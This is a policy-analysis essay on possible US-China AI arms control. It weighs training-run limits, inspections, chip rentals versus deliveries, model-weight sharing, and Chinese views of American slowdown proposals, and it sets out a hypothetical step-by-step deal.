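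Their model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which each country endorsed a policy it already favoured. Such statements need no inspectors, because neither side gains by breaking them. For the same reason, they cannot produce a limit on training, which each country would accept only if the other did too.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any treaty. They expect China to cheat while American law forces the United States to comply, and they say verification is almost impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief and a fraudulent email. (They note that the AI model Claude largely wrote this part of the article.) Their example is a good objection to a ban on military uses, but a weaker one to a limit on the size of training runs, which applies whatever the model is for. They also cite chip smuggling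 as evidence that arms control would fail, but the policy they favor, denying China American technology, depends on stopping the same smuggling.

The dispute over leverage is partly about how long it will last. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that chips will remain a chokepoint, because smugglers evade the controls and developers find ways to do more with less compute. This is a bigger problem for an export ban, which has to stop China from getting enough chips, than for a conditional offer of access, which only has to be worth something to the buyer. If the value of access is falling, that is a reason to offer it soon and to ask for modest commitments in return.

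*The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay from China Focus, applies a test from the political scientist William Norris to trade with China. Under this test, economic pressure works when the target needs the trade more than the sender does, cannot easily buy elsewhere, and can accept the concession demanded. Chips partly meet the first two conditions, since Chinese companies are short of them but Beijing is willing to do without. Whether they meet the third depends on the concession. China could accept declaring its largest data centres, but it would be unlikely to accept a permanent American lead in exchange for H200s.

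### How the offer looks from Beijing

Chinese commentators see American talk of slowing down AI as another way to hold China back. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes experts who say that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both want to contain China. The experts call instead for coordination between the major economies and for "open, inclusive governance".

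These commentators have some evidence. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, but he also urged governments to stop selling advanced chips to China and to keep democracies' lead "as large as possible". Under those terms, China would have accepted the slowdown and still lost access to the chips.

China also has practical reasons to refuse. According to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, China is closing the gap in models and adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, so a limit now would constrain it just as its advantages began to matter. The Soviet precedent may also discourage China from agreeing. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American visitor recalls mentioning Soviet-American nuclear coordination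 at a meeting in Beijing and being told, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark is weak evidence of policy, but McGuire reports a similar view among Chinese military strategists.

The United States might not need China's agreement for a short slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. If American companies slowed, Chinese ones would have less to copy. Gan's 12-month window rests on similar reasoning. Both suggest that the United States would need a bargain mainly for a slowdown longer than several months.

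### An illustrative deal

In a hypothetical deal, whose terms neither government has proposed, the United States and China each promise to keep every training run below 10²⁷ operations for two years. Each time China passes a check, Washington licenses more American compute for Chinese companies. China releases larger rare-earth quotas at the same pace, so it also has something to withhold.

| Step | What happens | What the United States has lost if China then stops | What China has lost if the United States then stops |
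|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventories (months 1–3) | Both declare their advanced chips and large data centres. Chinese companies rent 50,000 H200s outside China. | Three months' use of the chips, and the secrecy of its list | The secrecy of its list, including any smuggled chips |
| 2. Inspections (months 4–6) | Each side checks sites and chips that it picks at random. The rental rises to 100,000. | Another three months' use, and some secrets of its data centres | Some secrets of its data centres, and chips its companies now rely on |
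| 3. Training checks (months 7–9) | Each side checks the other's large training runs. Washington ships 50,000 chips to inspected sites in China and permits hosted access to some American models. | Those chips, whatever Chinese developers learned from the models, and any progress it gave up | Future chips and model access, more secrets, and any progress it gave up |
| 4. Renewal (every three months) | The checks continue, and Washington ships another 50,000 chips each time. | Every chip delivered so far | The next delivery, the rented chips and model access |

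The United States risks little at the first step. In three months, 50,000 H200s could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, less than a sixth of the limit. China risks more, because an honest inventory would show Washington how many smuggled chips China has and perhaps who supplied them. Washington could promise not to act on chips that China declares. The two sides could also first exchange hashes of their lists, then open the lists one site at a time as inspections proceed, so that neither would have to reveal everything before seeing whether the other kept its word.

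Inspections permanently expose some of each side's secrets. If Washington then cut China off, Chinese companies would also lose 100,000 chips at once. Beijing has a recent reason to worry about that, because the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after its release, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. The deal could require three months' notice before a cut-off, unless inspectors reported a breach.

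Such a promise would still depend on American politics. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicts that Congress will tighten export controls further. Congress could also end the licences, whatever the president had signed. The rare-earth quotas would give China some protection, because it could use them to respond to a broken promise within weeks without breaking the training limit.

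The training limit becomes the main risk at the third step. A country that kept to it while the other secretly trained a larger model could lose more than any shipment of chips was worth. The United States would also have to accept checks on its own developers, including on their unreleased models. Otherwise, China would be limiting its training in exchange for a few months' use of chips, with no assurance that its gap with the United States was not widening.

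The deal has no final tranche in the ordinary sense, since the rentals and quotas continue as long as both sides comply. But the two-year term creates an end date, and each side might cheat as that date approaches. They could reduce this risk by negotiating a renewal well before then.

### Why delivered chips and weights change the bargain

Renting out a chip gives the supplier more leverage than delivering it, even though the chip does the same work either way. If an H200 is useful for five years, Washington provides twenty times as much computing by delivering one as by renting it out for three months, and it cannot take any of that computing back after delivery.

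The threat to stop shipments also weakens with each shipment. After the first shipment of 50,000 chips, stopping would cut the total China would have received three months later by half. After four shipments it would cut that total by a fifth, and after eight by only a ninth. Washington could slow this decline by sending newer chips each time, but those would also let China break the training limit faster. The 200,000 chips from the first four shipments could reach 10²⁷ operations in less than five months.

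A better version of the deal would therefore rely on rentals for longer and keep deliveries small. Washington could set the size of deliveries by the ratio of American to Chinese compute, as Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, has proposed stopping sales whenever the American advantage falls below 10 to 1. The ratio is hard to measure. For 2025, the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. The inventories in the first step would allow a better estimate of the ratio, if inspectors could confirm them.

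Mistakes in deciding which chips to export would have effects for years. Phillips-Robins and Tan think DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips it imported before the United States tightened its export rules in 2023.

Hosted access to models is easier to withdraw than chips, and Chinese developers want it. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, reports that Chinese researchers use American models through foreign intermediaries, although American companies officially bar this use. But Chinese authorities have told users to avoid Anthropic's models because they fear surveillance, and American politicians would object to sharing the most capable American models. Washington could limit distillation by offering older models or capping the number of questions.

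Model weights are a much worse inducement than compute, because the supplier cannot take back a copy. Chinese open-weight models are also so close behind the best public American ones that the weights of an older American model would give China almost nothing new. China would value only the weights of the newest models, which the United States has the most reason to keep.

China could still promise not to publish the weights of models above an agreed level of ability. Anyone with an internet connection could detect a breach, though no one could reverse it. MacCarthy and Schonander reject trading better chips for limits on Chinese open models, partly because Beijing would suspect an attempt to weaken its companies abroad. But MacCarthy also reports that China is already moving to require its most capable models to be closed. China might therefore make this promise for little in return, and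 Washington should not offer much for something China was about to do anyway.
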